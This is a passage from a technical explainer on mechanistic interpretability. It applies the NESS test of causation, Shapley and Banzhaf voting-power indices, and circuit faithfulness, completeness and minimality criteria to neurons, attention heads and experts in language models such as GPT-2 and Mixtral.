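A NESS cause is anything connected to the effect by a chain of direct NESS causes. In the pollution example, C is one polluter's unit and W is any four of the others. C only has to be necessary for one set to be sufficient, which Wright calls weak necessity. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the effect would not have happened without C.

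### Which of the six are causes?

The NESS test needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so suppose the outcome is that the KL stays below 0.5. L5:3846 and L12:14182 together give a KL of about 0.2. Neither is enough alone, since even L14:11888, the single neuron with the strongest effect, gives a KL of 0.68. L5:3846 and L12:14182 are therefore both NESS causes. L14:11888 is one too, because pairing it with L5:3846 lowers the KL to 0.07.

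Four of the five pairs that include L14:11888 have a KL below 0.5, so at least two of the three remaining neurons also qualify. At least five of the six neurons are therefore NESS causes of the preserved output, although none is a but-for cause. This conclusion assumes that switching on more of the neurons never raises the KL back above 0.5. Beckers's definition also covers every value the other variables could take, while the experiment only compared working neurons with neurons set to zero.

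The results depend on the cutoff. Removing L14:11888 and L5:3846 raises the KL to 0.65, more than removing any other pair. This is enough to break the output at a cutoff of 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.7 requires removing a third neuron as well. A neuron's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal that includes it and breaks the output, so it also changes with the cutoff.

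| KL cutoff | Smallest removal that breaks the output | Responsibility of L14:11888 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Four or more neurons | 1/4 or less |
| 5 | No removal is enough | 0 |

L14:11888 is also sufficient by itself at 0.7 but not at 0.5. Under Halpern's modified definition, the pair L14:11888 and L5:3846 is a cause at 0.5, while at 0.7 the set of three is a cause instead. At a cutoff of 5, the same network's output counts as preserved even without any of the six neurons, so none of them is a cause under any of these definitions.

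Some cutoffs are easier to interpret than others. On the rough estimate above, vowel-initial words keep 61% of the probability at a KL of 0.5 and tie with other words at 0.69, so a cutoff of 0.7 roughly marks the point where vowel-initial words lose their lead. Shilov and colleagues treat an output as preserved at a KL of 0.2 or below and as disrupted at 0.7 or above, so the outputs at 0.65 and 0.68 are neither. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces yes-or-no verdicts with a graded score, but the analyst still has to choose how to measure the effect on the outcome.

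### Small contributions

In their joint article *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) disagree about whether a small contribution counts as a cause when a larger one is enough alone. In their example, one voter with 2N votes and another with N both support a measure that needs 2N votes. Because the larger voter is enough alone, the smaller one seems unnecessary for any sufficient set. Wright counts the smaller voter as a cause by describing the larger one as having cast "at least N" votes. This is true, and a set described this way needs the smaller voter's N votes to be sufficient. Puppe rejects this approach and says that the smaller voter is not a cause.

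Wright would likewise call the voter with 3 votes in the previous section a cause, although that voter's degree of responsibility was zero. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes a similar case in which Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. He reads the NESS test as excluding Jane, and finds this hard to accept if her share rises to 99% of a lethal dose. But counting her as a cause at 99% and not at 1% would require a threshold somewhere in between. He prefers to treat anyone who contributed as a cause.

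Applying Wright's "at least" description to a neuron is like turning its activity partway down. With L14:11888 at half strength, the output could depend on a neuron that makes no difference when L14:11888 is at full strength. But by the same reasoning, a great many of the other neurons in these layers could count as causes, if each adds even a little. Wright accepts contributions "no matter how minimal", and he and Puppe rely on a separate legal rule to excuse people whose share was trivial. Someone who wants a short explanation of a network needs a similar rule, which the NESS test does not provide.

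At a cutoff of 0.5, at least five different pairs of neurons can each preserve the output, and the NESS test also gives no basis for choosing among them.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, show that an irrelevant fact can pass the test if we allow contrived conditions. Suppose a set of conditions N is enough to start a fire in a man's basement while he is wearing a blue shirt. The condition "either he is not wearing a blue shirt or N holds" doesn't guarantee a fire by itself. It does when combined with the fact that he is wearing the shirt, so that fact counts as a NESS cause of the fire. Fumerton and Kress suggest excluding conditions that have a sufficient condition hidden inside them. The problem is less pressing in a network because the variables are neurons that an experimenter can switch on and off, and nobody has a reason to invent a variable like this one.

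### Backups and duplicates

The NESS test is also supposed to separate causes from backups that played no part. If two fires merge and burn down a house, Wright counts both as causes. If the second fire arrives after the house has burned down, he counts only the first, because a sufficient set containing the second would also have to include the house still standing when that fire arrived.

Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright can exclude backups only by requiring a special causal kind of sufficiency, which risks explaining causation in terms of itself. This is a serious problem for a theory of what causation is, but it matters less here because Beckers takes the mechanisms in a model as given, and a network's mechanisms are known.

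Beckers finds a different fault in the plain NESS test. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw her rock, so Billy's rock hits the bottle. A chain runs from her not throwing, through his rock hitting an intact bottle, to the bottle breaking, so under the test her inaction is a cause of the breakage. Beckers's revised definition also requires that the cause could be changed so that it no longer leads to the effect along the same chain or any part of it. Suzy's throw meets this condition when she does throw, but her inaction fails it when she doesn't, because her throw would have broken the bottle by a more direct route.

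The order of the layers partly settles whether any of the six neurons are backups that act only when another is missing. L14:11888 is in the last of the six layers, so the other five neurons act before it and can't respond to its removal. They contribute the same amount whether or not it is present. Within the group, this is duplication and not preemption, although layers after the fourteenth could still compensate. The evidence is less clear for the earlier neurons, because a later neuron in the group might become more active when one of them is removed.

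### What the averages leave out

The NESS test applies to one outcome on one occasion, but each KL value in the table is an average over 100 prompts. Removing L14:11888 and L5:3846 gave an average of 0.65. That could come from a moderate change on every prompt, or from a KL of 4.5 on 14 prompts and 0.02 on the other 86. In the second case, the two neurons would be critical for some outputs and almost irrelevant to most. Shilov and colleagues chose prompts on which the whole group had already passed their tests, so the results may not describe every use of "an".

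The 64 combinations also describe an altered network, because nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers were off. With those neurons on, losing one of the six could matter less if the others support the six, or more if they counteract them. The earlier experiment on 8,000 prompts suggests that together the others counteract the six. Removing only the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99, while removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the six, gave 3.15. The six may therefore be less redundant in normal use than the table suggests.

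### A copying group with one critical neuron

Not every group is redundant. Another community, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. One prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and stops just before the name should reappear. The intact model predicts "Delta", but without the seven neurons it predicts "location". Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of these neurons in the same way as before. Removing L23:6134 alone raised the average KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

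On average over the prompts, L23:6134 is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 at any cutoff between 0.05 and 7.37. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time from each of these groups would notice L23:6134 immediately but find nothing among the six neurons that shape the word after "an".

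## Heads and neurons scored as voters: the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

Removing neurons one at a time tests each one only with all the others in place. Voting theorists faced a similar problem, because a single vote almost never changes a result. They developed voting-power indices, which average over many possible combinations of votes to measure how often a voter would be decisive. Researchers now use the same averages to score neurons, attention heads and whole layers.

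### How often a voter is decisive

Suppose n voters join a coalition one after another, in random order. The voter whose arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all n! orders in which that voter is pivotal. It is a special case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of any joint effort. If v(S) is the payoff that a group S can secure without anyone else, player i's Shapley value is

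φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)], summed over all orders

where Pᵢ is the set of players who come before i. In an election, v(S) is 1 if S can win and 0 if it can't.

The Banzhaf index ignores order and counts coalitions. The other voters can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, and the index is the share of these that lose without voter i and win with i:

Bᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S without i

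*Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) describes the Banzhaf measure as a voter's chance of being pivotal if everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

Under both indices, a voter's power can be out of proportion to the number of votes the voter holds. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51. Any two of them can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the shareholder with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others. The second shareholder to join is pivotal in every order. Each shareholder is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. Each is also decisive for two of the four possible coalitions of the others, the ones with exactly one member, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2.

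The Shapley value has a special status among such averages. According to Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The players' values add up to the total payoff.
- Players who always add the same amount have the same value.
- A player who never adds anything has a value of zero.
- If one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of that player's values for the two.

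The Banzhaf index meets all of these except the first.

### Eleven voters and a hundred and one

Suppose an odd number n of equal voters decide by majority. By symmetry, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n. A voter is decisive when the other n − 1 voters split evenly, so the Banzhaf index is the share of their vote combinations that do. That share is C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2)/2ⁿ⁻¹, where C counts the ways to choose half of the other voters. By Stirling's approximation, it is about √(2/(πn)). A voter's degree of responsibility in a unanimous vote is 2/(n + 1), because (n − 1)/2 others must switch before that voter is decisive.

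| Measure | Formula | n = 11 | n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/n | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Banzhaf index | about √(2/(πn)) | 0.246 | 0.080 |
| Responsibility in a unanimous vote | 2/(n + 1) | 0.167 | 0.0196 |

When the number of voters rises from 11 to 101, each voter's Banzhaf index falls only to a third of its former value, while the other two measures fall to roughly a ninth. The Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, but the Banzhaf indices add up to 2.7 for 11 voters and 8.0 for 101.

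The two indices average over possible votes, so they describe a voting rule rather than a particular election. All eleven voters have the same index whether Mr. B wins 11–0 or 6–5, including any who voted against him. Responsibility depends on the votes actually cast, so it rises from 1/6 for each winning voter at 11–0 to 1 at 6–5.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, combine the two approaches. They list every winning coalition that the people who voted for the winning side could form among themselves, then take the share of these coalitions in which a given voter is critical. For an 11–0 vote, the share is 252 out of 1,024, or 0.246. It rises to 0.75 at 7–4 and 1 at 6–5.

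### When the payoff is a plain sum

To score components as voters, a researcher has to choose a payoff, some measure of the output when only the components in S are on. If the payoff is a sum in which each component i adds a fixed amount cᵢ, switching on i raises it by cᵢ whichever others are on. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both averages of these increases, so both equal cᵢ. For example, if the log odds for the word after "an" were exactly additive, both values for L14:11888 would be about 4.6, the contribution we estimated for it earlier.

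The table applies three payoffs to the eleven components that each add 1 to the margin for "Rome".

| Payoff | Effect of removing one component | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| Whether "Rome" wins | 0 | 0.091 | 0.246 |

The indices add nothing in the first row, but they are useful when the payoff has a threshold or when one component's effect depends on another. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives the example of two components that play the same critical role when only one is necessary. Removing either one alone has no effect, but both have the same positive Shapley value. The formulas in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) imply that Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only when three or more components interact.

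A real network's logit difference is not a plain sum in this sense, because removing one component changes what later layers add. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that a measure of the flow of attention through a network gives exact Shapley values, but only for players in the same layer, because blocking an earlier layer would change the flow through later ones.

### Filters, heads and experts

In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou extended the method to large networks. Their players were the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the payoff was its accuracy. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average value. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random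 filters left accuracy unchanged. This network's accuracy therefore depended heavily on a few filters, whereas the result of a landslide election doesn't depend on a few votes.

Shapley values can also be negative, which identifies components that reduce a network's performance. In a second network, which classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced set of photographs. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

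Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, improved XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads, by removing heads with negative Shapley values. They trained the model on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then estimated each head's contribution to accuracy in 15 languages, using 512 examples per language. One head in layer six helped in Swahili and hurt in the other 14 languages. Removing the harmful heads, between four and nine per language, raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese.

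The Shapley values were only partly responsible for the gains. An older ranking based on gradients did equally well in Chinese and Hindi and slightly worse in the other 13 languages. When Held and Yang had the model label parts of speech in Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) scored the 144 heads in each of two models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 67 English constructions. The task was to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. This gave each construction a profile of 144 values, and they sorted the profiles into ten clusters. Constructions that linguists group together often landed in the same cluster. One cluster contained most of the rules about where words such as "ever" can appear, but also irregular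 past participles.

Removing the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction, 7% of the total, substantially reduced accuracy. Averaged over constructions, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of heads removed. This fits many modest contributions better than one critical head, but averaging could also hide sudden drops that occur at different points for different constructions.

More recent studies score larger parts of larger models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight blocks called experts in each of its 32 layers. A small part of the network, called the router, chooses two experts per layer for each token. They estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts on arithmetic, then tested the ranking on school maths problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring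 experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. Without the 40 highest-scoring experts, the model solved none of the problems.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats whole layers as players, with the model's success at predicting text as the payoff. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 maths problems, using an approximation that considers heads in pairs, and finds the highest values in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Such approximations can be risky when an output is highly redundant. In the eleven-component example, turning on only two components, or turning off only two, never changes the winning word, so none of the eleven would appear to matter in tests of single components and pairs.

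### The cost of sampling

Exact values require the payoff for every coalition, and 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. If n equal voters decide by majority and we sample m orders, the typical error in a Shapley–Shubik index is √((n − 1)/m) times its true value. With 1,000 orders, the error is about 10% for 11 voters and 32% for 101.

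Weak components are the most expensive to measure. Held and Yang stop sampling a head once they are confident that it does no harm. They use a bound on the error after t samples:

error ≤ σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

Here σ is the standard deviation of the samples, R is their range and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Held and Yang use R = 1 and δ = 0.1, which makes the second term 10.2/t. Even if every sample gives the same result, a head that adds ten percentage points to accuracy needs at least 102 samples, and one that adds a tenth of a point needs more than 10,000.

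Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation by sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt. In their face classifier, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling, and the two sets of estimates closely matched. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same strategy. It works well for finding a few important components but does little to rank the many weak ones. Sampling can still be slow for a large model. Dixit and colleagues took almost nine days on one GPU to sample 1,000 orders for Mixtral.

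### Coalitions that never occur

Most coalitions in these averages are states the network never enters in normal use. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so in a model with 144 heads, networks with ten working heads count as much as networks with 140. The Banzhaf value of a head in that model depends almost entirely on networks with 54 to 90 working heads. A component's score may therefore mostly reflect how it behaves in a badly damaged network.

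Held and Yang partly avoid this problem by ignoring coalitions with fewer than half of the heads. But if an output could survive the loss of any half of the heads, their shortcut would give every head a value of zero. The shortcut is therefore more likely to miss mechanisms that are more redundant.

*SHAPE* (2026) uses only the combinations of experts that a router selects, and divides the usefulness of each combination equally among its members. The scores resemble Shapley values but aren't meant to equal them. This approach suits models that leave most of their experts off for any given token. In an ordinary transformer, every head runs on every input, so the full set is the only combination that occurs naturally.

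### What equal shares hide

Suppose eleven equal voters all vote yes. The table compares rules that require one, six or eleven votes.

| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Felsenthal and Machover's measure | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 0.091 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.167 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/11 under all three rules, because equal voters must have equal shares of a fixed total. If eleven heads each have a value of 1/11, removing one might destroy the output, or removing ten might leave it intact. The Banzhaf index distinguishes majority rule from the other two, but it gives the same score to a voter whose yes is enough to pass the motion and a voter whose no is enough to block it. The measures in the last two columns distinguish all three cases because they are calculated from the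 votes actually cast.

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't show whether two neurons have overlapping functions, and suggest measuring interactions between pairs. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) identify neurons that work together by looking for groups whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each neuron separately.

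### Credit and causation

The conditions that single out the Shapley value are about fair division, but causal contributions need not divide into shares. Felsenthal and Machover give an example of what can go wrong. One shareholder has 6 votes, another has 5 and five others have 1 each. A motion needs 11 votes to pass, and everyone supports it. If we rescale the Banzhaf indices to add up to 100%, the largest shareholder gets 47.8% of the credit. If this shareholder buys one of the single votes and casts all 7 for the motion, their credit falls to 47.2%, even though they contributed more.

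Felsenthal and Machover attribute the paradox to the rescaling, because the situations in which different voters are critical overlap and so can't be treated as separate parts of one total. The Shapley–Shubik index avoids this particular paradox, rising from 0.524 to 0.533. But it also divides a fixed total among the voters, which is hard to reconcile with the 6–5 election, where the outcome depended completely on each of six people.

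Both indices also ignore how voters influence one another. Bovens and Beisbart discuss five voters who always agree, so every vote is 5–0 and no single vote is ever pivotal. But if four of the voters copy the fifth, the fifth controls every result. Bovens and Beisbart therefore propose a measure based on what would happen if a voter switched and everyone who follows that voter responded.

They illustrate it with three judges who decide by majority, named after members of the US Supreme Court. Thomas follows Scalia 90% of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently. Scalia's influence is 0.9, Thomas's is 0.5 and Ginsburg's is 0.1. If Thomas and Scalia agree just as often, but only because they share political views, Scalia's influence falls to 0.5 and the other two scores stay the same. The voting records would be identical in both cases, so calculating the measure requires information about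 causes that the records don't contain.

Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, propose a simpler version, in which a voter's power is the probability that the outcome would have been different if the voter had voted differently. Early components in a network resemble opinion leaders, since later layers respond to what they add. An ablation measures this influence because the later layers run again on the altered stream, whereas a list of direct contributions omits it. Shapley values computed from ablations also include it, but they average it over artificial coalitions.

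To apply Beisbart and Bovens's measure to a network, one would change one component on real inputs, let the rest respond and record how often the output changes. This avoids artificial coalitions, but it is the but-for test averaged over many inputs, so redundancy is still a problem. Beisbart and Bovens prove that if a vote doesn't influence any other vote, their measure equals the chance that the vote is critical. Five voters who always agree because they hold the same views therefore each have zero power, although together they decide every election.

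## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: what must a circuit with spare parts include?

A voting-power index gives every component a score, but explaining a behaviour also requires deciding which components to include. A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Later researchers often use this circuit as a benchmark. Several of the circuit's heads do little unless other heads fail.

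The task is to supply the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from templates and measured the logit difference between the two names. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

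### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activity with its average on sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This preserved information about grammar and removed information about which name was repeated. They worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads that directly changed the logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups.

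| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Pass information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
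| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted another mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

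Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check for others they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to do the copying, the kind of self-repair that resembles preemption. The two negative name movers also pushed less strongly against "Mary", and one began to push towards it. Wang and colleagues then classed as backups the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

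The circuit includes only attention heads. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour, so the MLPs may have redundancy of their own that Wang and colleagues did not investigate.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit C. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally and the rest are ablated. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K.

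- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond in the same way to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every head matters in at least one situation.

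The 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Each head passed the minimality test, although the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the original. Completeness was harder to satisfy. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, but a greedy search for subsets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

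A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. By that test it was better than the full circuit, which is twice its size. However, ablating the name movers damaged this circuit far more than the model, which still had the backups.

A simple case shows why the tests conflict. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either component A or component B works. The circuit {A} is faithful, and nothing can be dropped from it. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still works, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} is complete, but it contains a spare part, because removing either component would leave it faithful.

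The spare part, B, passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because it matters once A is removed. Under a stricter definition, a circuit is minimal only if removing any component would make it unfaithful. {A, B} does not meet this definition because it remains faithful without B. No circuit for this network is both complete and minimal in the strict sense.

### What happens when the circuit is removed

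Later researchers often replace the completeness test with a simpler one, in which they remove the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the result "kill" and put it on the same scale as faithfulness. Let Y(S) be the average logit difference after patching the heads in S with their activity on an altered prompt. Then

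faithfulness = [Y(heads outside C) − Y(all heads)] / [Y(no heads) − Y(all heads)]

kill = [Y(no heads) − Y(C)] / [Y(no heads) − Y(all heads)]

Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the intact model. Kill is 1 if patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. In the either-or network, {A} has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0, while {A, B} scores 1 on both.

If the heads' contributions simply add, faithfulness and kill both equal the circuit's share of the total. Any six of the eleven components behind "Rome", for example, score 6/11 on both. A difference between the two scores therefore indicates that the circuit interacts with the rest of the network.

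Removing the whole circuit is a weaker test than the original one, because it can miss differences that appear only when part of the circuit is removed. Consider six of the eleven components again, looking only at which word scores highest. The six produce "Rome" without the other five, and removing all six changes the network's answer to "Paris", so they pass both the faithfulness test and the removal test. But if we remove one of the six, the remaining five produce "Paris", while the network's remaining ten still produce "Rome".

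### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in terms of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount. The paper's circuits consist of connections between components, called edges, so a circuit can include one of a head's inputs and leave out another.

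Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison of noising and denoising implies that noising is better at finding the inputs to AND gates and denoising at finding the inputs to OR gates. The table shows what each method finds in a two-input gate and the fewest inputs that a circuit needs for each test.

| Gate | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for removal to break the gate fully |
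|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both inputs | One or neither | Both | Either one |
| OR | One or neither | Both inputs | Either one | Both |
| ADDER | Both inputs | Both inputs | Both | Both |

A search may find one input to an OR gate or neither, depending on its method. When a greedy search noises the first input, the output doesn't change, so the search discards that input. The second input is then necessary, so the search keeps it. Testing the inputs in the reverse order would have kept the other one. A method that estimates each input's effect with all the others intact finds neither.

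Chen and colleagues ran each search with both noising and denoising. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They then tested the labels on GPT-2's indirect-object task. Removing one input to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one input to an OR gate did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did much more damage than removing one. Most OR gates joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

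The measured proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depend on the search method. ACDC, a greedy method, found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, found far fewer OR edges. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, found few AND or OR edges and many more ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EAP and Edge Pruning favouring edges with large individual effects. The labelling method also assumes that the noising and denoising searches keep the same number of edges. If noising keeps many more, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND edges. The counts are therefore weak evidence about how much redundancy GPT-2 contains, although ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output with all three methods.

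### One head's effect depends on the others

Real heads rarely behave exactly like one of these gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. They compare a normal prompt with an altered one and define three quantities:

- The head's own effect is the rise in the logit difference when the experimenter restores the head's normal activity during a run on the altered prompt. This is what denoising measures.
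- The noising effect is the fall in the logit difference when the experimenter gives the head its altered activity during a run on the normal prompt.
- The interaction is the noising effect minus the head's own effect.

In the either-or network, A has an own effect of 1 and a noising effect of 0, so the interaction is −1. If the network needed both components, the own effect would be 0, the noising effect 1 and the interaction +1. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is also limited by how much the change of prompt alters the head and the rest of the network. The two rankings of GPT-2's heads had a rank correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names.

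The two rankings miss different members of the circuit. With unrelated names in the altered prompt, the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) had an own effect of 2.58, the largest of any head. Its interaction was −2.28, so its effect under noising was only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by own effect, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Ranking by own effect put eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads outside the top 26. These heads help to detect a repeated name, which the altered prompt doesn't contain.

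When a researcher patches several heads together, the joint effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. For the circuit's 26 heads, that makes about 67 million interaction terms, none of which can be learned by patching heads one at a time.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one combined interaction, between the circuit and the 118 heads outside it, on 1,000 pairs of prompts.

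| Heads ablated | Average fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. By the formulas above, the circuit has a kill of 1.29 and a faithfulness of 0.61. That faithfulness is well below the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two teams ablated heads differently. Wang and colleagues substituted average activity, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activity from individual altered prompts.

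Ablating the circuit left the logit difference at about −1.2, clearly favoring "John", if the intact value was close to Wang and colleagues' 3.56. Ablating the other 118 heads as well brought it back to roughly zero. So the heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference toward "Mary" by 1.44 when the circuit is working, and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

The effect of these heads depends on what the other heads are doing, and so does the effect of the negative name movers inside the circuit. Ablating one S-inhibition head halved the harm that the two negative name movers did, and ablating the name movers turned one of those negative name movers into a head that helped. A list of the heads for and against "Mary" is therefore accurate only for a particular state of the network. We can't work out what the heads for "Mary" would do alone by subtracting the effects of the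 heads against it.

In the same measurements, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they look more like extra contributors than idle reserves. Another backup head, L10H2, fits the label "backup" better, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated.

### Four grades of minimality

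Even without backups, "minimal" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, using an example network that takes two inputs, x and y, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR. XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component 1 computes y, components 2 and 3 each compute x, components 4 and 5 each compute x XOR y, and component 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs y. A circuit is faithful if it also always outputs y.

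| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {1} |

The second row shows that pruning one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Each component of {1, 2, 3} seems essential when we remove it alone, but we could remove 2 and 3 together because they cancel each other out.

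A greedy search that prunes until no single component can be removed is guaranteed to reach the second grade but not the third. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of greedy pruning reaches the third grade if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Wang and colleagues' results show that monotonicity can fail in GPT-2. If we count a circuit as faithful when its faithfulness gap is at most 0.2, their 13-head circuit is faithful, the 26-head circuit that contains it is not, and the whole model is.

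When faithfulness is monotonic, blocking sets offer another way to find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit, or a cut set in the terms used earlier. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the eleven-component example, any six components form a blocking set, so a circuit can leave out at most five and must include at least six.

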